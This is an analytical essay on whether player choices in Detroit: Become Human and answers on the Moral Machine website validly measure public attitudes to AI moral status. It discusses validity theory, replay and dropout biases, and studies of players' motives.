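# Whether choices in games and interactive fiction validly measure public attitudes to AI moral status

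## Moral status, attitudes and what makes a measure valid

Story games and websites have recorded many of the choices people make about imaginary machines. Players of *Detroit: Become Human* control androids in a society where people own them, and visitors to the Moral Machine website decide whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Some commentators treat these records as an opinion poll on what people owe to artificial intelligence (AI). Judging whether the records measure such opinions requires some terms from philosophy, economics and psychology.

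Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, argues that people's beliefs about AI will shape norms, regulation and decisions about rights, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A society that wrongly believes machines have feelings might divert resources to them from people and animals who need them, or oppose safety measures as cruel. It might also inflict suffering on an enormous scale if machines do have feelings and it denies this.

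### Moral status and moral consideration

A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the consequences for others. *Moral Status* explains that a painting or a car has no moral status because it has no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for it, even if damage to it matters to its owner. Many philosophers call a being with moral status a "moral patient".

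Philosophers disagree about what a being's moral status requires of others. For utilitarians, it means that the being's welfare counts in the sum that determines the best action. On non-utilitarian views, it gives others reasons to act for the being's sake that come before any such sum and may conflict with it, and ignoring those reasons wrongs the being. Some of these views also allow degrees of moral status. The highest degree, full moral status, carries a very strong presumption against killing the being, even to save several others.

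Good treatment is poor evidence of moral status, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It may be worse for a parent to kill her own child than a stranger's, yet the two children have the same status. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might harden them towards other humans, not for the animals' own sake. Similarly, a player may refuse to shoot an android because she dislikes what shooting would make of her, or wants to spare the human child who is watching, while still thinking of the android as a thing.

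Moral consideration is the degree to which people take a being's interests into account. Researchers can measure it whether or not the being has moral status. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) equates it with inclusion in the "moral circle", the imagined boundary around everyone whose fair treatment matters. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, use the term more loosely, for a group of related debates about moral patients, moral circles and rights. They add that people can give an entity moral consideration without attributing intrinsic moral value to it.

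People have routinely denied moral status to foreigners, women and disabled people, who had it all along. A survey taken at the time would have measured that attitude accurately, but not whether it was correct. Surveys and experiments can likewise measure what people think they owe AI systems, but what people actually owe them depends on moral philosophy and on what the systems are like inside. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) finds substantial uncertainty about these questions, even among specialists.

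### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks the public about AI and morality may be asking any of four things.

One question is whether an AI system is conscious, or could be. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) defines subjective experience as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, through perceptions such as sight or feelings such as pain. Consciousness is the capacity for such experience, and sentience is the capacity for experience that feels good or bad. Whether an AI system is conscious is a question of fact, even if nobody yet knows how to settle it, and a person can answer it differently for today's systems and for those of 2100.

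Whether a machine is conscious and whether its consciousness would matter morally are separate questions. Long and colleagues address them with a normative premise, that consciousness suffices for being a moral patient, and a descriptive premise, that certain computational features suffice for consciousness and will exist in some AI systems soon. A person can accept either premise and reject the other. Harris and Anthis list scholars who base moral status on autonomy, rationality or virtue instead, so a person who doubts that machines can feel may still think that some machine deserves consideration. Caviola points out that people may also believe that an AI is sentient and give it little moral consideration, much as many do with animals.

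A third question is how machines should treat people. Here the machine acts and people may be wronged. Someone who decides that a self-driving car should swerve away from a child expresses a view about what the car's makers owe the child, not about what anyone owes the car. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, research on how machines should decide has outpaced research on whether machines deserve moral consideration. Readers could therefore mistake the larger datasets for evidence about AI moral status when they may instead measure views on how machines should decide.

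Legal rights are only one way of giving a being consideration, and states grant them for many reasons. In 2010 the Japanese town of Nanto entered Paro, a care robot in the shape of a seal, in a household registry. In 2017 Saudi Arabia made a robot named Sophia a citizen. Neither decision required anyone to believe that the machine could suffer. A person might also think that a sentient AI would matter a great deal but oppose giving it a vote for fear of losing control over it. Dreksler and colleagues therefore asked respondents separately how likely subjective experience in AI is, how confident they would need to be of it before giving moral consideration, which protections and rights should follow, and what governments should do. A single scene in a game can raise all of these questions at once, but the player makes only one choice in response.

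### Attitudes, and preferences stated or revealed

An attitude is a fairly stable evaluation of something, inferred from what a person says or does. In the introduction to *The Handbook of Attitudes*, Albarracin and colleagues (2005) note that hundreds of definitions exist and call the one by the psychologists Eagly and Chaiken perhaps the most conventional: a psychological tendency to evaluate a particular entity with some favour or disfavour. Eagly and Chaiken distinguish this inner tendency from the responses that express it, and a choice in a game is only a response. The definition also requires a particular entity, the "attitude object", which a game choice may not identify. A player who spares an android may be evaluating that character, the actor who plays it, androids in fiction generally, or AI systems in the world.

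Economists draw a different distinction, between stated and revealed preferences. In *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, Carson and Czajkowski say that stated preference data come from choices in hypothetical situations presented in a survey, while revealed preference data come from choices in actual markets. For moral questions, revealed preferences can be defined more broadly as those inferred from choices with real consequences for the chooser or for others. For example, if developers want to drain a wetland, a resident who ticks "yes" in a survey to a ten-dollar tax to save it states a preference, while a neighbour who sends ten dollars to the wetland's trust reveals one.

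A choice in a game is hard to classify as either a revealed or a stated preference. It has a real consequence, since the player sees one scene and misses another, and so it reveals a preference about entertainment. But no android gains or loses anything by it, so as evidence of how the player would treat an actual android, the choice is at most a stated preference.

Even real choices need interpreting. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the main reply, that choices are actions and depend on what the chooser believes as well as what she wants. Choices also depend on the options available. A polite dinner guest leaves an apple that is the only fruit in the bowl, but takes it when there is also an orange. Someone who saw only the first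 dinner might conclude that she dislikes apples. In a game the writers decide the options, and a player who can only shoot or lower the gun cannot call for help.

### Construct, convergent and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users claim it captures. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but calling the test a measure of proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, and the test might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator then has to look for evidence that distinguishes the two interpretations, such as whether the scores also correlate with students' career aims.

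A player might spare an android out of concern for it, curiosity about the plot or a wish to keep a favourite character alive. One of Cronbach and Meehl's methods for testing what a measure captures is to compare groups that ought to differ on it. If sparing androids measures concern for machines, members of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots should spare more of them than other players do. Finding this difference would not prove that the choice measures concern, but finding no difference would cast serious doubt on that interpretation.

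Convergent validity is agreement between a measure and other measures of the same thing. For example, the same pupils should do well on a dictation and a multiple-choice spelling test. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that the methods should be as different as possible. They call every test a "trait-method unit" because scores vary partly with the trait and partly with how people respond to the format. Two multiple-choice tests may agree because some pupils are good at multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske also say that a measure should not agree too closely with measures of other things. If the players who spare androids are exactly those who spare every other character in the game, their choices measure how merciful they are in games.

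Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts later attitudes or behaviour outside the test. An employer might test how well applicants manipulate blocks only because the scores may forecast how well they will work on an assembly line. Similarly, game choices might forecast who will be rude to a chatbot next month, and they would then have predictive validity even if nobody knew why.

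### From a choice to a policy

A measure can be valid for one use and not for another, so the intended use has to be stated. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, divides the use of a test score into four inferences: from an observation to a score, from the score to performance across the test setting, from that performance to performance in the real world, and from there to a decision. The guide recommends focusing the evidence on the most questionable inference. *Validation of educational assessments* matches each inference with suitable evidence, such as the authenticity of the setting when a test result has to hold in real life. The same method gives six steps for games and dilemma sites.

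1. **A player picks an option.** The record has to show what the player chose and which alternatives were on offer.
2. **The pick expresses an attitude.** The player chose because of how she evaluates the android, and would choose much the same way again.
3. **The attitude concerns real AI.** It reaches beyond a fictional android with a human face to the software and robots that exist or soon may.
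4. **The players resemble the public.** People who buy the game or visit the site hold roughly the views of people who do neither, or analysts can correct for the difference.
5. **The attitude holds when something is at stake.** The player would still favour the machine if doing so cost her money, convenience or safety.
6. **Policy, or an AI's values, should follow it.** Lawmakers or developers have good reason to act on what the public thinks.

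The last step differs in kind from the others, because no observation of what people think establishes what anyone should do. Public attitudes might be evidence of what people owe AI, but this is doubtful where the public knows little about how the systems work. Caviola expects expert judgement to be closer to the truth about sentience. Public attitudes might also deserve weight because citizens are entitled to a say in the rules they live under, even when they are mistaken. This democratic reason is the stronger one, and it requires no claim about what AI systems are.

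The large samples usually cited in defence of game data reduce only random sampling error. Suppose 70% of players spare an android. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), so the 95% margin is about ±2.8 percentage points with 1,000 players and ±0.09 with a million. Suppose also that 30 of those 70 points come from players who spared the android only to see what it would do later, so that 40% of players acted out of concern. Reading the 70% as concern then overstates it by 30 points at either sample size, and the smaller margin makes the wrong figure look precise.

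Adding more players of the same kind does not fix the later steps either, since the android is still fictional and players still give up nothing by their choice. A large sample does help somewhat at the fourth step, because analysts can reweight it to match the population, provided that the site recorded who the players were and that players resemble non-players of the same age, sex and so on. Doubts about each step also compound, so someone who is 80% confident of each of the five steps after the first, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% confident that all five hold.

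### Why use such data at all

Choices in games are plentiful and cheap to collect. Players take part for their own amusement, so researchers do not have to pay for each answer, and a popular game or website collects choices from many countries in one format. A conventional survey firm would charge heavily for the same reach. Games also present situations vividly. A survey respondent reads a paragraph about a hypothetical robot, whereas a player may spend ten hours with one before deciding its fate. Most people have seldom thought about the moral status of AI, so those hours may produce a more considered response than a survey question would, but players may also be responding to the music and the script.

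The better reason is that the ideal data do not exist. To observe what people would give up for an AI with moral status, researchers would need a system that most people agree has it, and such systems are scarce at best. Environmental economists have long had a similar problem with goods that nobody buys or sells, such as the survival of a remote species. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016) write in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* that stated preference methods are the only known way to estimate what people would pay for such goods. This argument partly applies to AI, since it justifies asking hypothetical questions and a game is one way of asking them. But the answers still need to be checked, and economists have argued for decades over whether answers to hypothetical questions match real payments. Economists also design their questions to measure what people would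 pay, with a stated cost and outcome, while a game's writers design theirs to keep people playing.

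## Players' choices about androids in Detroit: Become Human

*Detroit: Become Human* is a story game that the Paris studio Quantic Dream released for the PlayStation 4 in May 2018. It is set in 2038, when people buy human-like androids to clean, nurse, labour and fight for them. Some androids, called deviants, have broken free of their programming and have feelings and wills of their own. The player controls three androids in turn. Kara, a housekeeper, runs away with a young girl called Alice to escape Alice's violent father. Markus looks after an elderly painter and later leads an android uprising. Connor hunts deviants for the police and may become one himself. By January 2026 the game had sold more than 15 million copies, according to a press release, Quantic Dream's *Detroit* (2026). Unlike many other games with androids, it also publishes what its players did to them.

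### How the game turns play into percentages

The story has 32 chapters. The player's decisions in one chapter, and her performance in its action scenes, can change much later chapters. All three androids can die. The story then continues without Kara or Markus, but another android of the same model replaces Connor.

After each chapter the game displays a flowchart of the chapter's branches, with the player's own path highlighted. It can also display world statistics, the percentages of players worldwide who took each branch. *Rise of the machines*, a 2019 conference paper by the psychologist Elisabeth Holl, gives an example from the first chapter. Connor enters a flat where a deviant is threatening a girl, and he may notice a pet fish floundering beside its broken tank. In August 2018 the world statistics showed that 64% of players had saved the fish, 6% had left it on the floor, and 30%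 had never examined it. Among players who examined the fish, 91% saved it, and only this figure is evidence of how players treat a fish when they have to decide.

The percentages in Holl's paper cover people who had played the chapter and connected to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service. She asked the studio how many people that was but had received no answer when she wrote the paper. She also couldn't find out how the game counts someone who plays a chapter more than once.

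Replays could change the figures considerably. David Cage, the game's writer and director, estimates that 50 to 60% of players, or slightly more, replay at least one branch and that 3 to 5% see everything (quoted in Lagrange, 2023, *Individualized Communal Experience*). Players can also go back to some checkpoints and choose again, according to the fan-written Detroit: Become Human Wiki.

Lagrange's own survey suggests how much replays could affect the game's world statistics. She asked 268 players, many of them from online fan groups, what they did when Elijah Kamski, the inventor of androids, invites Connor to shoot an android named Chloe. Among those who later replayed the game and remembered their first choice, 191 (87%) had spared her and 28 had shot her. On the second playthrough, 92 of 211 players made the opposite choice. Since only 28 had shot Chloe the first time, at least 64 of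 the 92 must have switched from sparing her to shooting her. The share who spared her therefore fell from about 87% to between 43% and 70% among the same people. The world statistics would show this group as about 87% merciful if the game counted only first attempts, but between 65% and 78% merciful if it counted first and second attempts equally.

Players also see the percentages before they replay. Forty-five of Lagrange's respondents replayed partly to pick the least popular options, and 19 partly to pick the most popular ones. The percentages therefore influence some of the choices counted in later percentages.

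Some players also quit before the end. Cage says that more than 75% of players finish the studio's games, against 15 to 20% for the industry. Even at that rate, the players who quit can affect the result. Suppose that 100 people start the game, 75 reach the last chapter, and 60 of those 75 (80%) spare an android there. The share among all 100 would be 60% if none of the 25 who quit would have spared it, and 85% if all of them would have. Players who find sympathetic androids silly are probably more likely to quit, so the displayed figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

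Holl found that whole sections of the game open only to players who met certain conditions much earlier. Players whose Markus dies early never decide how his uprising ends, so the percentages for those scenes describe only players who kept him alive. The flowchart also included events that no player could reach, which the studio removed in update 1.06, according to the gaming site PlayStation LifeStyle.

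### Holl and Melzer's coding of the statistics

Holl and her colleague André Melzer turned the world statistics into a dataset. Each chapter of the game has three or more endings, and players can see an outcome's percentage only after reaching it, so Holl set out to play every possible outcome at least once.

Under the coding scheme in her 2019 paper, three trained coders would independently screen every decision and judge whether it was "ethically notable", meaning that it challenges the player's understanding of right and wrong or sets the player's goals against those of the story. They would note how many options the decision offered, which android the player controlled, which other characters it affected, whether these were human or android, and whether there was a time limit. They would then assign each moral decision to a "moral foundation", one of the basic kinds of moral concern that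 some psychologists distinguish. The usual list is harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Holl added liberty because the story is about oppression.

In *Moral minds in gaming*, Holl and Melzer (2022) classified 73.21% of the decisions in *Detroit: Become Human* as morally relevant, with harm and authority especially common. This percentage describes the game's script and does not depend on what players chose.

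Holl and Melzer also found that players tended to choose the moral option. Their abstract gives no figure for this, but Moini (2024), in the student essay *Morality, AI, and Humanity in Detroit*, attributes a figure of 62.24% to them. This must be the share of choices that were moral, combined across many decisions, rather than the share of players who preferred moral decisions, as Moini implies, because the world statistics contain no data on individual players. Moini adds that the game offers roughly as many moral as immoral options. If so, random choices would be moral about 50% of the time, and 62% is a fairly modest lean towards morality.

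The measure also depends on what the coders considered moral. At one point Kara needs somewhere for Alice to sleep. She can rob a shop to pay for a comfortable night, shelter in a run-down house with an unstable android, or sleep in a broken-down car. A player who puts the child's safety first may rank these options differently from one who puts the law first. A player who disagrees with the coders counts as immoral, even if she agonised over the decision.

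Players made more moral choices when they were under time pressure and when non-human characters were involved. The second result may reflect concern for machines, but there are several other possible explanations. The androids and the humans appear in different scenes, and the story is full of hunted androids and hostile people, so the androids may be easier to sympathise with. Players also play as androids throughout, so kindness to other androids can be loyalty to their own side. Holl argues that the game's graphics and story lead players to perceive androids as social agents equal to the human characters. If she is right, players who spare an android are treating it much as they would treat a person, in a story that has already established that deviants feel. They may not have considered what anyone would owe a machine.

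The effect of time pressure is similarly hard to interpret. Players may choose more kindly in timed decisions because their first reactions are kinder than their considered ones, or because the writers put timers on rescues and stand-offs, where the decent choice is usually obvious. The world statistics cannot show which explanation is right because nobody varied the timer while keeping the scene the same. Adding millions of players would not help, since the comparison is between timed and untimed decisions, and the game contains a limited number of each.

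Percentages without individual records also don't show whether players are consistent. Suppose that 60% of players spare one android and 60% spare another. The same 60% may have spared both, which would suggest a stable disposition to be merciful. Or 40% may have spared only the first, 40% only the second and 20% both, in which case sparing one android would not be a sign of such a disposition. Attitudes are by definition fairly stable, so a measure of them has to distinguish these cases. Nor can researchers use the world statistics to check whether players who spare androids hold particular views about AI, or are older, kinder or more religious than those who do not. Holl acknowledges that the percentages show behaviour "regardless of the underlying motivation" and that a game like this may attract a certain kind of player.

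### Observing and questioning individual players

A laboratory study can supply the missing individual records. In *To Kill or Not to Kill*, Holl, Steffgen and Melzer (2022) had 101 people play four chapters, which took about 55 minutes and included up to 13 moral decisions. The participants were 23 years old on average, 65 were women, and they typically played games for only about four hours a week. After a training chapter, 39 read a description of their character as a moral person, 42 read one that made the character morally detached, and 20 read nothing. They then wore a heart monitor while playing the other three chapters, including the one in which Kamski invites Connor to shoot Chloe.

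Holl and Melzer's poster *To Kill or Not to Kill* reports that participants made the moral choice 69.24% of the time. Moral choices significantly outnumbered immoral ones in eight of the 13 decisions, the reverse was true in two, and the other three showed no significant difference. Individual players chose the moral option between 22% and 100% of the time. The descriptions made no difference: players chose the moral option 69.88% of the time with the moral description, 69.71% with the detached one and 67.50% with none.

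The experiment reduces some doubts about the world statistics. Each participant's choices counted once, nobody dropped out between chapters, and most participants were not keen gamers. They still leaned towards the moral option, so the tendency is unlikely to come only from replays or devoted fans. Participants again made more moral choices under time pressure (72.08%) than without it (65.50%). But the timed and untimed decisions were still different decisions, so Holl and Melzer call this part of the design quasi-experimental. Reaction speed was related to choice in only two of the five untimed decisions.

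The researchers also measured each participant's empathy and "moral disengagement", the tendency to find excuses for harmful acts. If sparing characters in the game measures compassion, people with more empathy should do it more often. In her doctoral thesis, *Moral Decision-Making in Video Games*, Holl (2022) describes the results as inconclusive, both for what people chose and for how guilty they felt afterwards. With 101 participants, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship but would probably have detected a strong one.

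For *"I Don't Want To Shoot The Android"* (2022), Arrambide and colleagues interviewed 19 players about the reasons for their choices and gave them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores how much weight a person gives to concerns such as harm, fairness and authority. They found that players brought their moral intuitions from real life into the game and that their decisions also depended on how much they cared about the characters. Lagrange objects that the study overlooks how often these two motives conflict because the moral decision is not the one that benefits the character.

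Craig, Edwards and Edwards (2020), in *But They're My Avatar*, conducted 18 interviews with players about their attachment to the androids they controlled. Two themes emerged. Players explained their decisions by their android's emotions, or lack of them, and they also talked about strategy. The first theme is closer to moral consideration, because what an android seems to feel matters to the player. A player thinking about strategy may treat the androids well because they are useful in the game.

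Samples of 18 and 19 can show which motives exist but not how common each one is. Lagrange collected 268 completed questionnaires, in which people rated how often they had acted on each of five reasons during their first playthrough.

| Reason for choices on the first playthrough | Mean rating (0 = not at all, 7 = all the time) |
|---|---|
| It was what I would do | 5.50 |
| It benefited my favourite character | 4.50 |
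| It fitted the character's personality | 3.62 |
| It seemed most interesting for the story | 3.61 |
| It was the worst possible choice, and I wanted to see what would happen | 1.00 |

These are the best available figures on motives, but they rely on people's accounts of decisions they might have made years earlier. Lagrange notes that members of fan groups may want to come across as "the best fan", so they may be reluctant to admit that they tortured the heroes for fun. Answers also varied a lot between people, with standard deviations of about two points on each item.

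### Why players choose as they do

The high rating for "what I would do" is the strongest support for reading the choices as moral attitudes. Most players apparently do not treat the androids as toys, at least the first time they play. This fits what frequent gamers said in the focus groups that Holl, Bernard and Melzer held for *It felt wrong to me to play that way*. But a player may refuse to shoot Chloe for reasons unrelated to the moral status of androids, such as a dislike of guns or of taking orders from a billionaire. The players in the focus groups also said that they choose between playing for fun and playing for meaning according to their mood. The same player may therefore treat androids differently from one session to the next without any change in attitude.

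Role-play further weakens the link between choices and the player's own views. A player may have Connor shoot because a loyal police machine would, even though she finds it appalling. Character descriptions had no effect on choices in the laboratory experiment, which seems to count against this motive. But a page of text is a weak treatment compared with an hour of seeing and hearing Connor, and players may have formed their own idea of him. According to Holl's thesis, choices in the world statistics differed by which of the three androids the player controlled. Role-play could explain this, but so could the different dilemmas that Kara, Markus and Connor face.

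Attachment to a character is easier to detect. Lagrange's respondents felt most strongly that they were in Connor's shoes (5.61 out of 7), followed by Markus (4.92) and Kara (4.84). All three are androids, and the story gives all three feelings or the capacity to develop them, so a view about what androids are owed would not explain the preference for Connor. Lagrange suggests that players may like watching him develop empathy, or may be influenced by his being the only white man among the three. A player's choice to protect Connor at the expense of a nameless android therefore reflects, at least partly, how the player feels about Connor.

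Curiosity has little effect on players' choices in the first playthrough but a large effect in later ones. Of the 221 respondents who replayed the game, 191 wanted to discover parts of the flowchart they had missed, 185 wanted to change a few key decisions to get a different story, and 106 wanted to see what happened if their characters died. The effect is most striking in a choice about Alice, a child who turns out to be an android. When Kara has to accept this, the player can stay close to Alice or become distant. Among those who later replayed the game, 210 stayed close the first time and seven became distant. On the second playthrough, 143 of 202 players reversed their choice, so at least 136 people who had stayed close to Alice now became distant. It seems unlikely that so many people changed their view of androids between the two playthroughs. They presumably wanted to see the other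 version of the story.

Lagrange concludes that major choices "rarely vary" on replay. Her figures support this for Markus, where 26% of players switched between peaceful and violent revolution. They support it less well for Chloe, where 44% switched, and not at all for Alice.

Many players also want the story to end well. Respondents said that they usually thought about the outcome before choosing (5.67 out of 7) and that the possibility of losing characters affected how they played (5.22). Among those who replayed, 117 wanted everyone to survive and 113 regretted some of their choices and wanted a "perfect playthrough". A player with this aim spares an android if she expects mercy to pay off later, and she would sacrifice it if a walkthrough told her otherwise. Some people care about little else. Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia built their own story game, *The Great Fire*,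 and found that about ten per cent of players would do anything to win, according to Science in Public's *How good or evil are you when gaming?*

In the same experiments, the researchers displayed a meter that rated the morality of each decision. Most players ignored it when the right choice was clear but used it when the choice was ambiguous, so players take moral guidance from a game when they are unsure. *Detroit* has no morality meter, but its developers can steer players more subtly by choosing who suffers on screen and who has a sympathetic face. They also decide when a scene ends, which limits how long a player can consider the choice Kamski presents.

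### Chloe asks to leave

The studio has been most open about its steering of players in the case of Chloe, who greets them in the main menu each time they start the game. She is the same model as the android Kamski wants Connor to shoot. Quantic Dream's *How Chloe Became Human* (2021) explains how the team made players care about her. They wrote lines for particular days of the year, for the time since the player's last visit and for what the player had just done in the story, so that Chloe would seem aware of these things. Cage says this imitates a form of consciousness simply by multiplying the conditions that can trigger a line. The actress changed her performance slightly during the game to make players feel increasingly close to Chloe, and the camera stays near her face to bring out what the lead camera artist calls her "human fragility". Chloe also offers players an optional opinion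 survey.

After the credits, Chloe tells the player that their choices have awakened something in her and asks to be free, according to the gaming site Twinfinite's *Detroit Become Human* guide. If the player refuses, she stays but loses her memory, and if the player agrees, she walks away and the menu stays empty. Attack of the Fanboy, another gaming site, calls the screen "desolate" without her and notes that the player has no more conversations with her. She does not return even for a second playthrough, according to PlayStation LifeStyle (2018).

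Cage, the game's director, reports that a large majority of players let her go. He takes this as a sign that the team "had succeeded in creating an emotional stake around her". He thus treats the result as a measure of his team's storytelling, whereas someone studying public opinion might treat it as a vote for android freedom.

Many players then complained that she had gone for good. Guillaume de Fondaumière, one of the studio's two chief executives, asked on Twitter whether people who had freed Chloe would like a new one, and the answer was a clear yes. On 10 June 2018, within weeks of the game's release, the studio announced that it would follow "the popular vote" and let players get a new model while their original Chloe remained free. The patch came out on 15 June. People who had already released Chloe received an invitation to acquire another, and those who released her later had to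 restart the game three times first. The new Chloe does not share the old one's memories, as iCrewPlay's *La patch 1.04 di Detroit* (2018) explained to Italian players. By 2021 Cage was describing the patch more loosely, as a way to let Chloe come back after a while.

A critic for the Daily Dot, an online newspaper, summed up the players' reaction as "I want my beautiful blonde slave back". The critic complained that the studio had treated the reaction as a customer service demand when it could have hinted that these fans had missed the point.

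A player can think that Chloe deserved to leave and still miss having someone in the menu, and the patch supplied a new android rather than recapturing the original. Still, a player who freed Chloe because nobody should own an android has no good reason to order another. The requests for a replacement suggest that some players saw letting her go as the right end to a story, with no implications for the next android. The number of such players is unknown, because the studio did not publish how many players released Chloe or how many wanted a replacement, and the two groups may overlap only partly.

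The episode is unusual because players who were kind to an android lost something real, though it was only a companion on the menu screen. But the complaints suggest that many players did not know they would lose Chloe when they agreed to free her, so their choice does not show that they valued her freedom more than her company.

### The same 80% from different motives

A single percentage reveals little about players' motives. In an invented example, three groups of 100 players reach a scene where they can spare or shoot an android, and 80 in each group spare it. For simplicity, each player who spares it has exactly one reason, although Lagrange's respondents clearly had several at once.

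| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare it out of concern for androids | 65 | 15 | 15 |
| Spare it because they like this character | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Spare it to get a good ending | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Spare it to see what it does later | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| **Spare it in total** | **80** | **80** | **80** |
| Spare it if mercy leads to a bad ending | 75 | 40 | 70 |
| Spare it on a second playthrough | 75 | 70 | 40 |

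The world statistics would show 80% for all three groups, even though concern for androids accounts for 65 of the merciful choices in group A and only 15 in groups B and C.

The last two rows show how a researcher could tell the groups apart. If the writers changed the scene so that mercy led to a bad ending, and players knew it, the 40 people in group B who wanted a good ending would shoot, and the total sparing the android would fall to 40%, while group A would hardly change. On a second playthrough, the curious players would shoot to see the other branch, which would halve the figure in group C. Replacing the android with a plain delivery robot would similarly reveal which players had only liked the character.

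The share of players who spare the android equals the share with each motive multiplied by the probability that players with that motive spare it, summed over all motives. With five motives, there are nine unknowns, made up of five probabilities and four shares (the fifth share follows because they add up to 100%), and the world statistics provide only one equation.

The 20 players who shoot are no easier to interpret. One of them may believe that a real android with feelings would deserve full legal protection, but have Connor fire because his mission requires it. If all 20 are like her and the other 80 act out of concern, everyone in the group cares about androids. But the result would still be 80% if nobody cared about androids, with the 80 only wanting a good ending and the 20 indifferent.

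Lagrange's ratings suggest that people mostly choose what they think they would do themselves the first time they play, and explore more afterwards. First choices, recorded separately for each player, would therefore be much better evidence than the percentages on the flowchart. They would be even better if the same players also said what they think of real AI systems, and if some of them played a version of the scene in which mercy brought no benefit.

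## Forced choices in online dilemmas

Unlike the world statistics of *Detroit: Become Human*, data from the Moral Machine website let researchers estimate how much a single feature of a scene affects what people choose, because the site's makers varied the scenes at random and stored the answers. They launched the site in June 2016 to learn how people want self-driving cars to behave when a crash is unavoidable. Human drivers occasionally face such a choice. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, a truck driver in Ithaca, New York, lost his brakes on a hill in 2014 and killed a bartender when he steered into a café to avoid hitting some construction workers.

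### How the Moral Machine works

Each dilemma shows two drawings of a self-driving car that cannot stop. In one the car stays on course, and in the other it swerves. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The 20 possible characters include babies, pregnant women, doctors, criminals, homeless people and pets. Users answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they prefer, and the site offers no third answer.

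*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes dilemmas that users see in sessions of 13. One is entirely random, and the other 12 comprise two on each of six features of the characters: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and number. Each dilemma also randomly varies three features of the situation: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, these nine features allow about 26 million possible dilemmas. Volunteers around the world made 39.61 million decisions.

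After a session, the site shows users which character they spared most and how their priorities compare with the average. They can share this summary on social media, so some may choose answers to get an amusing result.

The drawings also leave out the uncertainty of real crashes. The Ithaca driver could hardly have known who was in the café, but the site's users are told who will die and whether each victim is a doctor or a criminal. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

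The possible victims in the Moral Machine never include machines, so the answers show what people want machines to do rather than what they think they owe machines.

### Turning clicks into preferences

The researchers summarise the decisions with a statistic called the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes and the others vary at random. For age, the formula is:

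AMCE = Σ [P(spared | young, *x*) − P(spared | old, *x*)] × *p*(*x*)

Here *x* is one combination of all the other features, and *p*(*x*) is the share of dilemmas with that combination. P(spared | young, *x*) is the probability that users spare a young group in such a dilemma. The Σ adds up the results for every combination.

In an invented example, 100 users answer each of four dilemmas that set a young group against an old one.

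| Group crossing legally | Group in the car's path | Users who spare the young | Users who spare the old | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Young | 80 | 20 | +0.60 |
| Young | Old | 90 | 10 | +0.80 |
| Old | Young | 45 | 55 | −0.10 |
| Old | Old | 65 | 35 | +0.30 |

Each combination makes up a quarter of the dilemmas, so the AMCE for youth is (0.60 + 0.80 − 0.10 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.40. The same 400 clicks also give an AMCE for crossing legally. Users spared the law-abiding group 80, 90, 55 and 35 times, or 65% of the time, and the jaywalkers 35%, so this AMCE is 0.30.

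Users favour the young on average, but not in every situation. In the third row, most users spare the old, who are crossing legally, rather than the young, who have walked into the car's path against the signal. The average of 0.40 alone doesn't show this reversal.

In the real data, the AMCE for youth was 0.49. Since users facing a dilemma about age had to spare one group and kill the other, they must have spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. The three strongest preferences were for sparing the young, sparing more lives, and sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

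The choice between humans and pets is the site's closest test of moral status, because it sets beings of different kinds against each other, but it shows only which kind people put first. Suppose one user thinks a dog's life matters a tenth as much as a human's and another thinks it doesn't matter at all. Both save the human from the car. Even when the choice is between five dogs and one human, anyone who simply adds up the weights and gives a dog less than a fifth of a human's weight will save the human, just as someone who gives dogs no weight would. So a large AMCE for humans over pets is compatible with almost everybody believing that pets have moral status.

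### What happens when people can choose equality

Users of the site cannot say that a car should ignore whether a pedestrian is a man or a woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether allowing this kind of answer changes the results. For their first study, they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, roughly matched to the two populations by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 2,352. They asked a separate question about each of eight dimensions, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. Of those analysed, 1,129 had been randomly assigned to choose only between the two groups, and the other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

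When people could choose between only two answers, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose to save women rather than men. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. The exception was whether to save more people or fewer.

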